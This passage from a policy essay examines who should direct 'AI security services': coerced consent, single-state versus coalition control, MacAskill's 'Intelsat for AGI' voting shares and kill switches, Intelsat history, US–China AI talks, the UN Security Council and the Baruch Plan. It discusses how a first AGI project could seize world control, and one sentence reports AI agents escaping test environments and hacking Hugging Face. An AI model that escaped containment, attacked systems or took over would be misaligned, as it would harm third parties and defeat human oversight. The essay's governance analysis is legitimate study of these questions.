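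A state's signature can also confer little legitimacy even when nobody has threatened force. Buchanan and Keohane think that a weak democracy's membership of the WTO is hardly voluntary, because staying out would be so costly. An AI security coalition could make staying out much worse by reserving advanced chips and new medicines for its members. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, sees an advantage in voluntary agreements over worldwide voting because each state can choose whether to join, which matters when some states have far more at stake than others. A state has very little choice if staying out would mean losing its hospitals' computers.

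Whether pressure undermines consent depends largely on where it comes from. A patient who agrees to an operation because she would otherwise die has still consented, unless the surgeon poisoned her. Similarly, a government that joins the coalition because it fears a rogue AI may be consenting freely, but not if it joins because the coalition has threatened its computers. Cutting off a country's chip supply is harder to classify. Countries do not normally owe one another advanced technology, but if the members bought up nearly all the world's chips and then offered to share them only with countries that joined, they would have created much of the need that made the offer attractive.

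A state that joined under pressure might consent later, if it could leave without severe hardship and chose to stay. The coalition could let a member leave and give up its vote and its share of the medicines, but it could hardly let the former member build a catastrophic AI. If the services would disable a state's data centre whether or not it had signed, the coalition's right to do so must come from the danger, not the signature. Signing would determine only what the coalition owed the state as a member, such as a vote or a hearing.

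## A leading state or a coalition in charge

Members of a treaty coalition have to agree on a director, a budget and a standard of proof before the coalition can direct AI security services. A single powerful state could skip those negotiations and run the services itself.

### The case for one state

Suppose an intelligence agency learns on Monday that a company abroad will begin a catastrophic training run on Thursday. One government can weigh the evidence on Tuesday and act on Wednesday, but a coalition might spend both days deciding which cabinets may see the intercepted messages, and every extra cabinet gives spies another place to steal them. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tentatively prefers an international AGI project to an American one. But he accepts that it would be more bureaucratic, and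 so might fall behind its competitors or make a mistake that lets an AI take over. Its secrets could also be harder to protect.

Responsibility is clearer when one state is in charge. If the services cut off a hospital by mistake, everyone knows which government gave the order, whereas the governments in a coalition of forty can blame one another. A democracy also already has courts, elections and a press. Democratic institutions have restrained governments in emergencies, as when the British Parliament refused to allow detention without charge for 90 days after the London bombings. A new international body would have to build these checks while trying to prevent a catastrophe.

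Most of these advantages go to the state's own citizens. Foreigners might be able to sue in its courts, but they have no vote, and elections could make their position worse. If officials can set how certain the services must be before acting, a government that wants to be re-elected has reason to require, say, 90 per cent certainty at home, where mistakes lose votes, but only 60 per cent abroad. Foreigners' own governments can protest, but to a state that can find and disable their machines.

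The case for putting one state in charge is therefore strong for domestic defences, such as making its own computers harder to break into, but much weaker for the worldwide surveillance and enforcement that Drexler's plan also requires.

### Whether the first AGI project could become a world government

The state that runs the services might also be the first to build AGI. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) considers whether the first organisation to build AGI could end up governing the world without having planned to.

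Their argument begins with the AGI's builders, who have to decide whom it obeys. The obvious choice is to give final authority to the project's governing board. If the AGI then speeds up AI research enough, the project will soon be the only one with superintelligence. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to keep anyone else from developing superintelligence. It could still share its power, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

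MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative. It requires very fast, sustained progress that happens mostly inside one project, and they say nobody knows whether progress will be like that. If it is, the same board could carry out a pivotal act one week and start a permanent security service the next. The choice of board would then matter more than the choice between the two approaches.

A company in this position would be under a government with far more force. The government could monitor the company and take it over once it became too powerful, so MacAskill and Hadshar think a company is the least likely of the candidates to become a world government. They would still prefer a government to lead from the start. Nobody designed company boards to govern political power, and a chief executive whose AGI obeyed him might ignore the board. They also expect a government would step in anyway, in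 haste and without foreign partners.

Only other states could check a leading state, by threatening war or refusing to supply equipment for making chips until it gave them copies of the model. Such threats work best early. The Netherlands could stop delivering chipmaking machines, but the chips already in the leading state's data centres would keep running, and a superintelligence might work out how to make the machines without Dutch help.

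A coalition would be even harder for outsiders to check, because it would have more force, fewer rivals and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. Its members would have to check one another. MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate how this could help. Suppose any democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and *n* leaders would have to cooperate to do it. The chance of autocracy is then 0.2^*n*, or 20 per cent for one leader and 0.16 per cent for four.

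The second figure assumes that the leaders go bad independently. In a comment on the piece, Ebenezer Dukakis pointed out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with political opponents at home. One movement could therefore win elections in several member states, and four leaders from the same movement would do little to restrain one another. The value of *n* also depends on the voting rules. If one member holds a majority of the votes, *n* is 1 for any decision that needs only a majority.

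Another commenter did not trust any government with AGI, because elected officials have never before had the chance to seize so much power so quickly. They wanted many people to train AI together on small computers they owned. That would spread power widely, but it would make it very hard to stop a member of the public from building something catastrophic.

MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a worldwide democracy, partly because they doubt the United States would accept the latter. They also think a coalition would achieve most of the gain in representation, since going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people said rule by a strong leader or the military is a good way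 to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

Counting in orders of magnitude makes sense if the aim is a variety of moral views among the people in charge. It makes less sense for a security service, because most of the people the service would watch are among the billions left out.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's own proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", borrows from the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which the United States and its allies founded in 1964. The project would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Its aims include preventing destructive uses of AI, though it is not a proposal for a police force. Its members would own the systems on which the strongest security services would run. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong and offers them for criticism.

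The nine founding members would be the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are essential to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance in chipmaking, so that China will be more willing to join later as an ordinary member. He admits that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to keep one country from making all the decisions.

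Members would pay for the project, own shares in it and vote in proportion to their shares.

| Shareholder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founding members | 15% in total | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% in total, half divided equally and half by population | Not specified |
| Later members, including companies | Up to 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

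The United States could take most decisions alone, because they need only a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. According to Forethought's draft treaty, major decisions include:

- which company builds the AGI, and when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs in order to run it);
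- limits on the model spec, for example to keep the AI from being loyal to one country or person;
- whether to exclude a country that wants to join, and whether a non-member is in good standing;
- how to enforce the agreements, and whether to amend the treaty.

On these matters the other members could refuse, but they could not get anything passed themselves, because the United States could always block it.

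Their influence also depends on details that the proposal leaves open. The draft treaty drops the second condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States would then need about 15 more percentage points, roughly what the other eight founders hold together. But companies can buy non-voting shares, and MacAskill does not explain how to count them. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and its votes disappeared, the American 52 points would be 67.5 per cent of the remaining 77, just over two-thirds, and the United States could take every major decision alone. The separate requirement for six of the nine founders to agree would prevent this.

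Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty limits the total computation used in training to 10^27 floating-point operations. Anyone who wanted to exceed the limit would need the organisation's approval, and inspectors would verify that the new model could not do much of the work of AI research. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would be in good standing and would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to some of the models, and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would cut everyone else out of AI-related trade.

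The organisation could change the limit over time. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include such changes, so the United States could apparently lower the limit on its own vote and forbid a training run that had been legal the day before. Amending the treaty needs a supermajority, and other founders could argue that changing the limit counts as an amendment, but it would be safer to settle this in the treaty itself.

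The founders would also divide physical control of the AI. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches. If it is technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that it would take six of the nine to unlock them. MacAskill wants these measures in case the United States seizes the data centres once AGI exists.

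The founders' switches are probably the best protection in the proposal, because the American majority cannot vote them away. But the founders have to unlock a model before anyone can use it, and a government whose soldiers are guarding the building might then copy the weights or disconnect the switches. A founder could also shut down the system wrongly. If each founder could do so alone, and each had a 5 per cent chance of making that mistake in a given crisis, the chance that at least one would make it is about 37 per cent.

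Because MacAskill wants to avoid locking in major decisions, all of these arrangements would be temporary. The members would have to replace them within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill and Hadshar think people will design a better permanent system after more thought and with AGI's help. However, the United States would negotiate that system after years of majority control, and Forethought says openly that the plan lets it "entrench its dominance in AI". US allies would have more bargaining power before they signed, when they could still threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China instead, or build their own AGI.

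### What a 52 per cent share leaves unilateral

One party would still make ordinary decisions. Several would carry them out, because private companies would develop the AI and the data centres would be spread across the founding countries, but this would do little to limit American control. The nine governments that would have agreed to the rules represent less than a tenth of the world's people, and many of the others might accept the limit on training mainly to avoid losing trade. The founders could try to stop a decision already taken by using their kill switches, but a country outside the group would have nothing similar.

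Major decisions are better checked, at least under the version that requires six founders to agree. The United States could not release an AI loyal to the American president, or start enforcing the treaty against a non-member, without persuading five other governments, although people in the target country would still not have agreed.

The line between the two kinds of decision would matter especially for security. Suppose six founders approve a policy of disabling any data centre that exceeds the training limit and ignores two warnings. Deciding which data centres have exceeded the limit might then count as ordinary administration, which the United States controls. The founders could insist on approving each target themselves, but they would lose some of the speed that makes a single commander attractive.

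### Intelsat from 1964 to 2001

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It wanted a worldwide satellite system that would spread its influence in developing countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other nations on it, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager.

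Each country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which officials estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Its share fell as new members joined, but the agreements guaranteed it would never go below 50.5 per cent.

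Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percentage points, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

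Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing. The interim agreements obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent ones, and negotiations began in 1969. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40 per cent regardless of how much the country used the system, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and let members set up separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had forbidden. Over the next three decades, Intelsat lost much of its business to domestic satellites, regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables. The rich countries lost interest, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

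The United States therefore gave up its majority within nine years, as it had expected to when it signed. This is evidence that a powerful state will accept a temporary advantage and keep its promise to renegotiate. But the United States had little to lose, because its telephone calls would still go through with 40 per cent of the votes and, as Forethought notes, armed forces had their own satellites. A state that gave up its majority over security services would let other countries decide when to use force, possibly on its own territory. It could hardly keep a private set of services as insurance, because the other members would have good reason to fear them.

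Satellites also needed ground stations, which a foreign country had to build or let Americans build, so the United States could not impose the system on anyone. Security services, by contrast, have to work even in countries that refuse them. A country that disliked Intelsat could also do without it or join a competitor, such as the small Intersputnik network that the Soviet Union launched in 1971. An AGI project that bans rival training would remove the kind of competition that ended Intelsat's dominance.

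Forethought argues that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, so they could demand more than they did over Intelsat. In the 1960s European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but realised that they did not have the technology and settled for the best terms they could get. Intelsat is a useful precedent for how a few countries can reach a quick agreement with a dominant partner, but it is weak evidence that the partner would later give up control of a coercive system.

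### What governments have agreed

Governments have not agreed to anything like joint control of advanced AI. The most important recent negotiations have been between the United States and China, and neither would easily let the other direct security services on its territory.

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The American statement calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according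 to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, leads the US side in the AI talks with China. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he has suggested the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, and that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next round was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

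An incident channel could prevent some disasters. If American security services disabled a Chinese data centre because a rogue AI was running there, a warning sent through it might keep Beijing from mistaking the operation for the start of a war. But the warning would not give China a vote on the operation or a way to stop it, and China would have to take the American explanation largely on trust.

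Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, a move China opposed. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said at the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Such regulation would presumably include a treaty that let other countries overrule Washington.

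Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. The two governments would also have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a human must do. Even with good monitoring, each country's own officers would approve its operations, as they do now, and neither country could veto the other's.

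## The UN Security Council as a model

In the United Nations Security Council, the United States and China can already veto each other's proposals on the use of force. The Council can also order nearly every state to act against a country that threatens peace. No other body has that authority, so the Council is an obvious candidate to direct AI security services worldwide.

### What the Charter provides

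In a collective security system, states promise to act together against any member that attacks another. Unlike a military alliance, which mainly prepares against outside enemies, such a system also has to deal with its own members. The founders of the United Nations wrote such a system into its Charter in 1945.

Under Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, member states give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and agree that it acts on their behalf. Article 25 obliges them to carry out its decisions. The stated purpose of giving a small group so much authority is to ensure prompt and effective action, which is also the main argument for putting one state in charge of AI security services.

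The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats, and the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, elects the other ten to two-year terms. Under Article 27, any decision that isn't procedural needs nine votes and the agreement of all five permanent members. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, but a vote against it is a veto. A state involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement. That rule does not extend to sanctions or force, so a permanent member accused of aggression can veto either one against itself.

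Before it can enforce anything, the Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39. The Charter does not define a threat, so the Council can act before anyone has attacked. Article 41 lets it order measures short of force, such as cutting off a country's trade or communications. If it considers these inadequate, Article 42 lets it use air, sea or land forces.

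Under Article 43, member states were to sign agreements placing some of their forces at the Council's call. Article 47 set up a Military Staff Committee of the permanent members' chiefs of staff to give these forces strategic direction. The drafters left the details of command for later.

No state ever signed such an agreement. In 1947 the Military Staff Committee reported that its members disagreed on basic points. The Soviet Union wanted the five permanent members to contribute identical forces, while the others would have accepted different forces of comparable value. The Council does send peacekeepers, usually with the consent of the parties to a conflict, but to fight a war it has to authorise willing states to use their own armies.

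All of this is very hard to change because Article 108 requires two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members, to approve any amendment. Each of the five can therefore block changes to its own status indefinitely.

### Measuring the inequality

In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a way to measure voting power, now called the Shapley–Shubik index. If the Security Council's fifteen members join a proposal's supporters one at a time, one of them will cast the vote that gives the proposal enough support to pass. A member's score is the share of all possible orders in which it casts that vote.

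An elected member casts the deciding vote only if it arrives ninth and all five permanent members have arrived already. It has a 1 in 15 chance of arriving ninth. The eight members ahead of it could be any of 3,003 different groups, of which 84 contain all five permanent members and three of the other elected ones. Its score is therefore

1/15 × 84/3,003 ≈ 0.0019, or about 0.19 per cent.

The ten elected members together have about 1.9 per cent of the voting power. Each of the five permanent members has about 19.6 per cent, roughly 105 times as much as an elected member. If nobody had a veto and any nine votes were enough, each of the fifteen members would have 6.7 per cent.

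Adding elected seats barely changes this. Before 1965 the Council had eleven members, six of them elected, and decisions needed seven votes. The same calculation gives those six a combined share of 1.3 per cent, so four extra seats raised the elected members' share by just over half a percentage point.

The index treats every voting order as equally likely, but real governments vote in blocs and bargain over the wording. Seven elected members who vote together can also block a proposal, because only eight votes remain and it needs nine. The index also makes power in the Council look more evenly spread than it is, because it leaves out the 178 UN member states without a seat at any given time. Still, power is less concentrated in the Council than in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", where the United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and score 100 per cent on the index for ordinary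 decisions.

### Four wars

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat, so it could not veto a response. Within two days the Council recommended that members help South Korea repel the attack and restore peace in the area. In July it recommended that they put their forces under a commander chosen by the United States, and it allowed him to fly the UN flag. The Council asked for reports but did not keep the power to approve his plans. After recovering the South, the commander, General Douglas MacArthur, sent his forces into North Korea with the General Assembly's encouragement, and China entered the war. By then the Soviet delegate had returned, and the Council could not agree on new instructions. Its original aim of restoring peace in the area was vague enough to cover conquering North Korea as well as defending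 the South.

Iraq in 1990 is the best case for letting states use force on the Council's behalf. The violation was plain, and Iraq was given time to withdraw. Nearly four months after it invaded Kuwait, the Council authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. An American-led coalition mostly kept to its aim, expelling the Iraqi army in about six weeks and stopping without taking Baghdad. But Yemen, which had voted against the resolution, lost its American aid, which makes it less clear that other poor members consented freely. The authorisation also had no expiry date. In 2003, after failing to get the Council's approval to invade Iraq, the United States and Britain cited the 1990 authorisation and later resolutions to justify the invasion.

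NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's permission. The Council had called the situation in Kosovo a threat to peace the year before, but Russia and China opposed the use of force and would almost certainly have vetoed a resolution authorising it. During the 78-day campaign, Russia proposed that the Council demand a halt and lost by twelve votes to three. It would have lost even with a majority, because three of the states taking part in the campaign had vetoes. Once Yugoslavia gave in, the Council authorised an international force and a UN administration for Kosovo. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo later called the campaign illegal but legitimate.

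Kosovo is the closest of the four wars to a pivotal act. A group of states acted because it believed the Security Council, the responsible body, could not, and then gave the Council a large part in what followed, much as Soares hopes an AGI team would do. The Council's cooperation afterwards is weak evidence that it approved of the bombing, because by June its members could only choose what to do about the result.

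In March 2011 the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya from Muammar Gaddafi's forces, but ruled out a foreign occupation. Ten members voted for the resolution and five abstained, including Russia and China. NATO soon took over the air campaign and continued it for seven months, until rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi. The governments running the campaign argued that civilians would not be safe while he held power. Russia and China replied that protecting civilians had become a pretext for changing the government. They could not end the authorisation, because Britain, France and the United States could veto any attempt to do so. Russia cited Libya that October when it and China vetoed a resolution on Syria.

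Because any permanent member can veto a resolution, it is hard to get the Council's permission to use force and equally hard to withdraw it. If a mandate has an expiry date, however, a single veto can end it by blocking its renewal. In July 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN arrangement for bringing aid into north-west Syria without the Syrian government's consent, and the arrangement lapsed. If the Council gave AI security services an open-ended mandate, any permanent member that liked how the director was using them could block attempts to end it. If the mandate had to be renewed every year, any permanent member could end everyone's protection.

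### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under international control. The plan grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the State Department earlier that year. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. This would have simplified inspection, because any uranium plant under national control would have been a violation, whatever its stated purpose. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. If a country seized the plants on its territory, the others would at least have had some warning.

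President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch added punishment for states that violated it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He demanded that no veto protect a state that broke its promise not to develop atomic weapons. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the control system was working. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the original report, thought the threat of punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to make the Soviet Union refuse.

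Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing bombs within three months, and he rejected any weakening of the veto. The Soviet Union had few reliable votes in the United Nations, so under majority rule an organisation dominated by America's friends could have inspected its mines and ordered its punishment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, and that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

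The commission endorsed the plan's main points at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in 1948. A forum post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, argues that the Soviet bomb test of 1949 effectively ended the chance of a central atomic authority. The much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

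*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies. It finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government may back a plan because it expects its rival to refuse and take the blame, or it may negotiate while secretly building the atomic bomb, as the Soviet Union did. A government's willingness to accept inspections of its own AI laboratories is therefore better evidence that it supports international control than its statements are.

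The 1946 plan might have failed even with a veto, because Stalin wanted a bomb and might have rejected any arrangement that denied him one. But the dispute over punishment would return with AI, because the leading state would again be asking its rivals to stop before it gave up its own advantage.

### The Council's discussions of AI

Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held another in September 2025. On 23 September 2026, France held the first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI spreads knowledge useful for cyber,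 biological and chemical weapons, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. He warned that anyone who claimed to be AI's only trustworthy steward could use that belief "to justify almost anything else", according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026). His warning would apply to a laboratory planning a pivotal act and to a state that insisted on commanding AI security services alone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also addressed the Council and asked governments for common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

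The two leading AI powers disagreed. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future and that governments should regulate on behalf of their own people. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. His complaint resembled the Soviet one of 1946, although this time the United States was not offering a plan.

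Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency* reports that Latvia, which held the presidency in November, said the Council intended to leave global rules for AI to the General Assembly. Latvia and Greece instead created an informal group of experts, which Security Council Report (2026) had recommended and which first met on 18 November. At a debate on 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and for "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The week before the debate, about 100 countries had tried and failed in Geneva to start negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) notes. Governments that cannot agree to negotiate limits on their own weapons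 are unlikely to provide the Council with an AI police force soon.

### An Article 43 for AI

If they did want to lend one, the Charter would give them an outline.

| In the Charter | For AI security services |
|---|---|
| Numbers and types of forces (Article 43) | The computing power, sensors, models and staff that each state would lend |
| Readiness and location of forces (Article 43) | Which services run all the time, and in whose data centres |
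| Rights of passage (Article 43) | Access to networks, electricity records and chip shipments |
| A say for states whose troops the Council wants to use (Article 44) | A say for states whose models or data centres the services need |
| Air-force units held ready for urgent action (Article 45) | Services with standing permission to block certain attacks |
| Military Staff Committee (Article 47) | A technical staff that tests the services and advises on their use |

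The old dispute over whether contributions should be identical or comparable would recur. If every permanent member had to contribute the same amount, the member with the least AI capability would set the limit, and the services might be too weak to stop anyone. If contributions only had to be comparable, the United States might supply the models while others supplied buildings and sensors. The services would then depend on American engineers, who could withdraw the models or refuse to update them. A state that lends troops can also withdraw them, which protects other countries from misuse by the Council. But the power to withdraw the models would give the United States a second veto, which it could use without casting a vote or explaining itself.

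The 1945 UN Charter left the command of UN forces to be decided later. States could not do the same with AI security services, because national officers can lead troops who have no UN commander, but someone must direct the software from its first day. The agreement would therefore have to settle whose instructions the services follow, whether the lender can override those instructions, and what the services do when the Council is deadlocked. Continuing under the last instructions during a deadlock would favour whoever wrote them, while stopping would favour whoever was about to attack.

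Without such an agreement, the Council would probably do what it did in Korea and authorise the state with the strongest forces to act. That state would direct the services under the UN flag, and the Council would have the most control over it before the first vote.

### Whether defence can wait for a vote

The Council took two days to recommend military help in Korea and almost four months to authorise force over Kuwait. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, observes that many UN procedures date from an era of telegrams, while threats now move at the speed of algorithms. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Council was briefed on such risks about two months later. Although nobody expected it to stop that attack, a body that meets at this pace could not direct a defence against a similar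 one.

Article 51 of the Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack until the Council has taken the necessary measures, but the state must immediately report what it does. A service that blocks hostile software on its own government's computers does not need to rely on Article 51, because it uses no force against anyone. For the same reason, most of what Drexler calls defence in advance could go ahead without a Council vote.

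Self-defence is harder to invoke for destroying a foreign data centre before it finishes training a dangerous model. Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and states disagree about whether it covers an imminent attack. A training run is further from an armed attack than troops massing on a border. The Council can act against a threat under Article 39, so the preventive operations that matter most to AI security most need its approval. These operations also usually leave the most time for a decision. A large data centre takes months or years to build, and a large training run can take weeks, so the Council could vote in time if the surveillance services gave it enough warning.

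The Council would have difficulty with a rogue system that copies itself across twenty countries in an afternoon. It would have to approve rules beforehand, which might allow the services to isolate any machine running a confirmed copy but require a separate vote before they destroyed hardware. The rules would need to be far narrower than the Libya resolution, because a service told to take "all necessary measures" against rogue AI could disable most of a country's computers without exceeding its mandate.

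### When the suspect holds a veto

Many of the most advanced AI projects are in the United States and China. If the services needed the Council's approval for each operation, either government could veto action against a project on its own territory or in a country it wanted to protect. Brazil and Nigeria would have good reason to refuse to sign an agreement that let the services disable data centres on their territory but not in the countries best able to build a catastrophic system.

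Defenders of the veto argue that the United Nations would break down if it tried to enforce its decisions against a permanent member. All five have nuclear weapons, and a war with one of them would be just as dangerous if the Council had the nine votes to authorize it. This argument is strong when the violation is a conventional invasion, which most of the world would survive, but weaker when the violation might kill everyone, because leaving the violator alone could then be as dangerous as fighting it. The danger of nuclear war would remain, though, and a Council without vetoes might still decide not to act.

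The rule on abstention could be extended so that a state accused of building dangerous AI could not vote on enforcement against itself, but this would require an amendment that each permanent member could block. The General Assembly can partly work around a veto. In 1950 it declared that it could recommend collective action, including force, when a veto prevented the Council from acting. In 2022, after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the Assembly used this procedure to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia did not withdraw, since the Assembly can only recommend action.

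States could also avoid amending the Charter by writing a separate treaty with its own voting rules, as Baruch wanted. A permanent member could agree in advance to lose its vote whenever inspectors accused it. But the treaty's members would still need the Council's authorisation or a claim of self-defence to use force against a state that had not joined. China and the United States would also both have to accept the terms the Soviet Union refused in 1946. The United States demanded those terms when it could count on a majority of the votes.

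The two countries might find it easier to give each other a physical means of stopping a dangerous project than to give up their votes. Each could install shutdown devices in the other's largest data centres, similar to the kill switches in MacAskill's proposal, and use them without a Security Council resolution. Neither could then use its veto to protect itself from the other. But each could also threaten the other's economy, and countries without switches would have no more say than they do now.

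## Private companies in charge, and the chartered-company precedent

Companies own most of the large data centres that AI security services would run on, and they build the strongest models. Bostrom (2025) writes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that he knows of no frontier AGI project run by a national government or an international organisation. A state or coalition that wanted AI security services would therefore probably buy them from a company, and that company might end up deciding what the services do.

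Private companies have commanded armies before. From about 1600, several European governments gave groups of merchants a monopoly on trade with a distant region, along with powers that normally belong to a state. These chartered companies could build forts, raise troops, wage war, make treaties, collect taxes and run courts. The English East India Company began with a few ships and eventually ruled much of India, while remaining subject to the law in London.

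### The English East India Company

Elizabeth I granted the East India Company its charter on 31 December 1600. The charter gave the merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia for fifteen years and let them make rules for their own members and employees. Later monarchs added to these powers. In 1661 Charles II allowed the company to send out warships and to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, and in 1668 he leased it Bombay for ten pounds a year.

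Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the East India Company was a kind of government long before it conquered Bengal. In settlements such as Madras and Bombay it taxed residents, judged crimes and minted coins. It took its authority partly from English charters and partly from grants by Asian rulers, and could appeal to one against the other. If Stern is right, there was no one moment when the government in London could decide whether a trading firm should become a state.

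Robert Clive, a company officer, led about 3,000 soldiers against the much larger army of the nawab (ruler) of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. He had made a secret agreement with one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, who held back his troops during the battle and became nawab after it. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whose side had lost to the company the year before, granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, which allowed a business in London to tax many millions of people. The company went on collecting during the famine of 1769–70, which killed a large part of Bengal's population.

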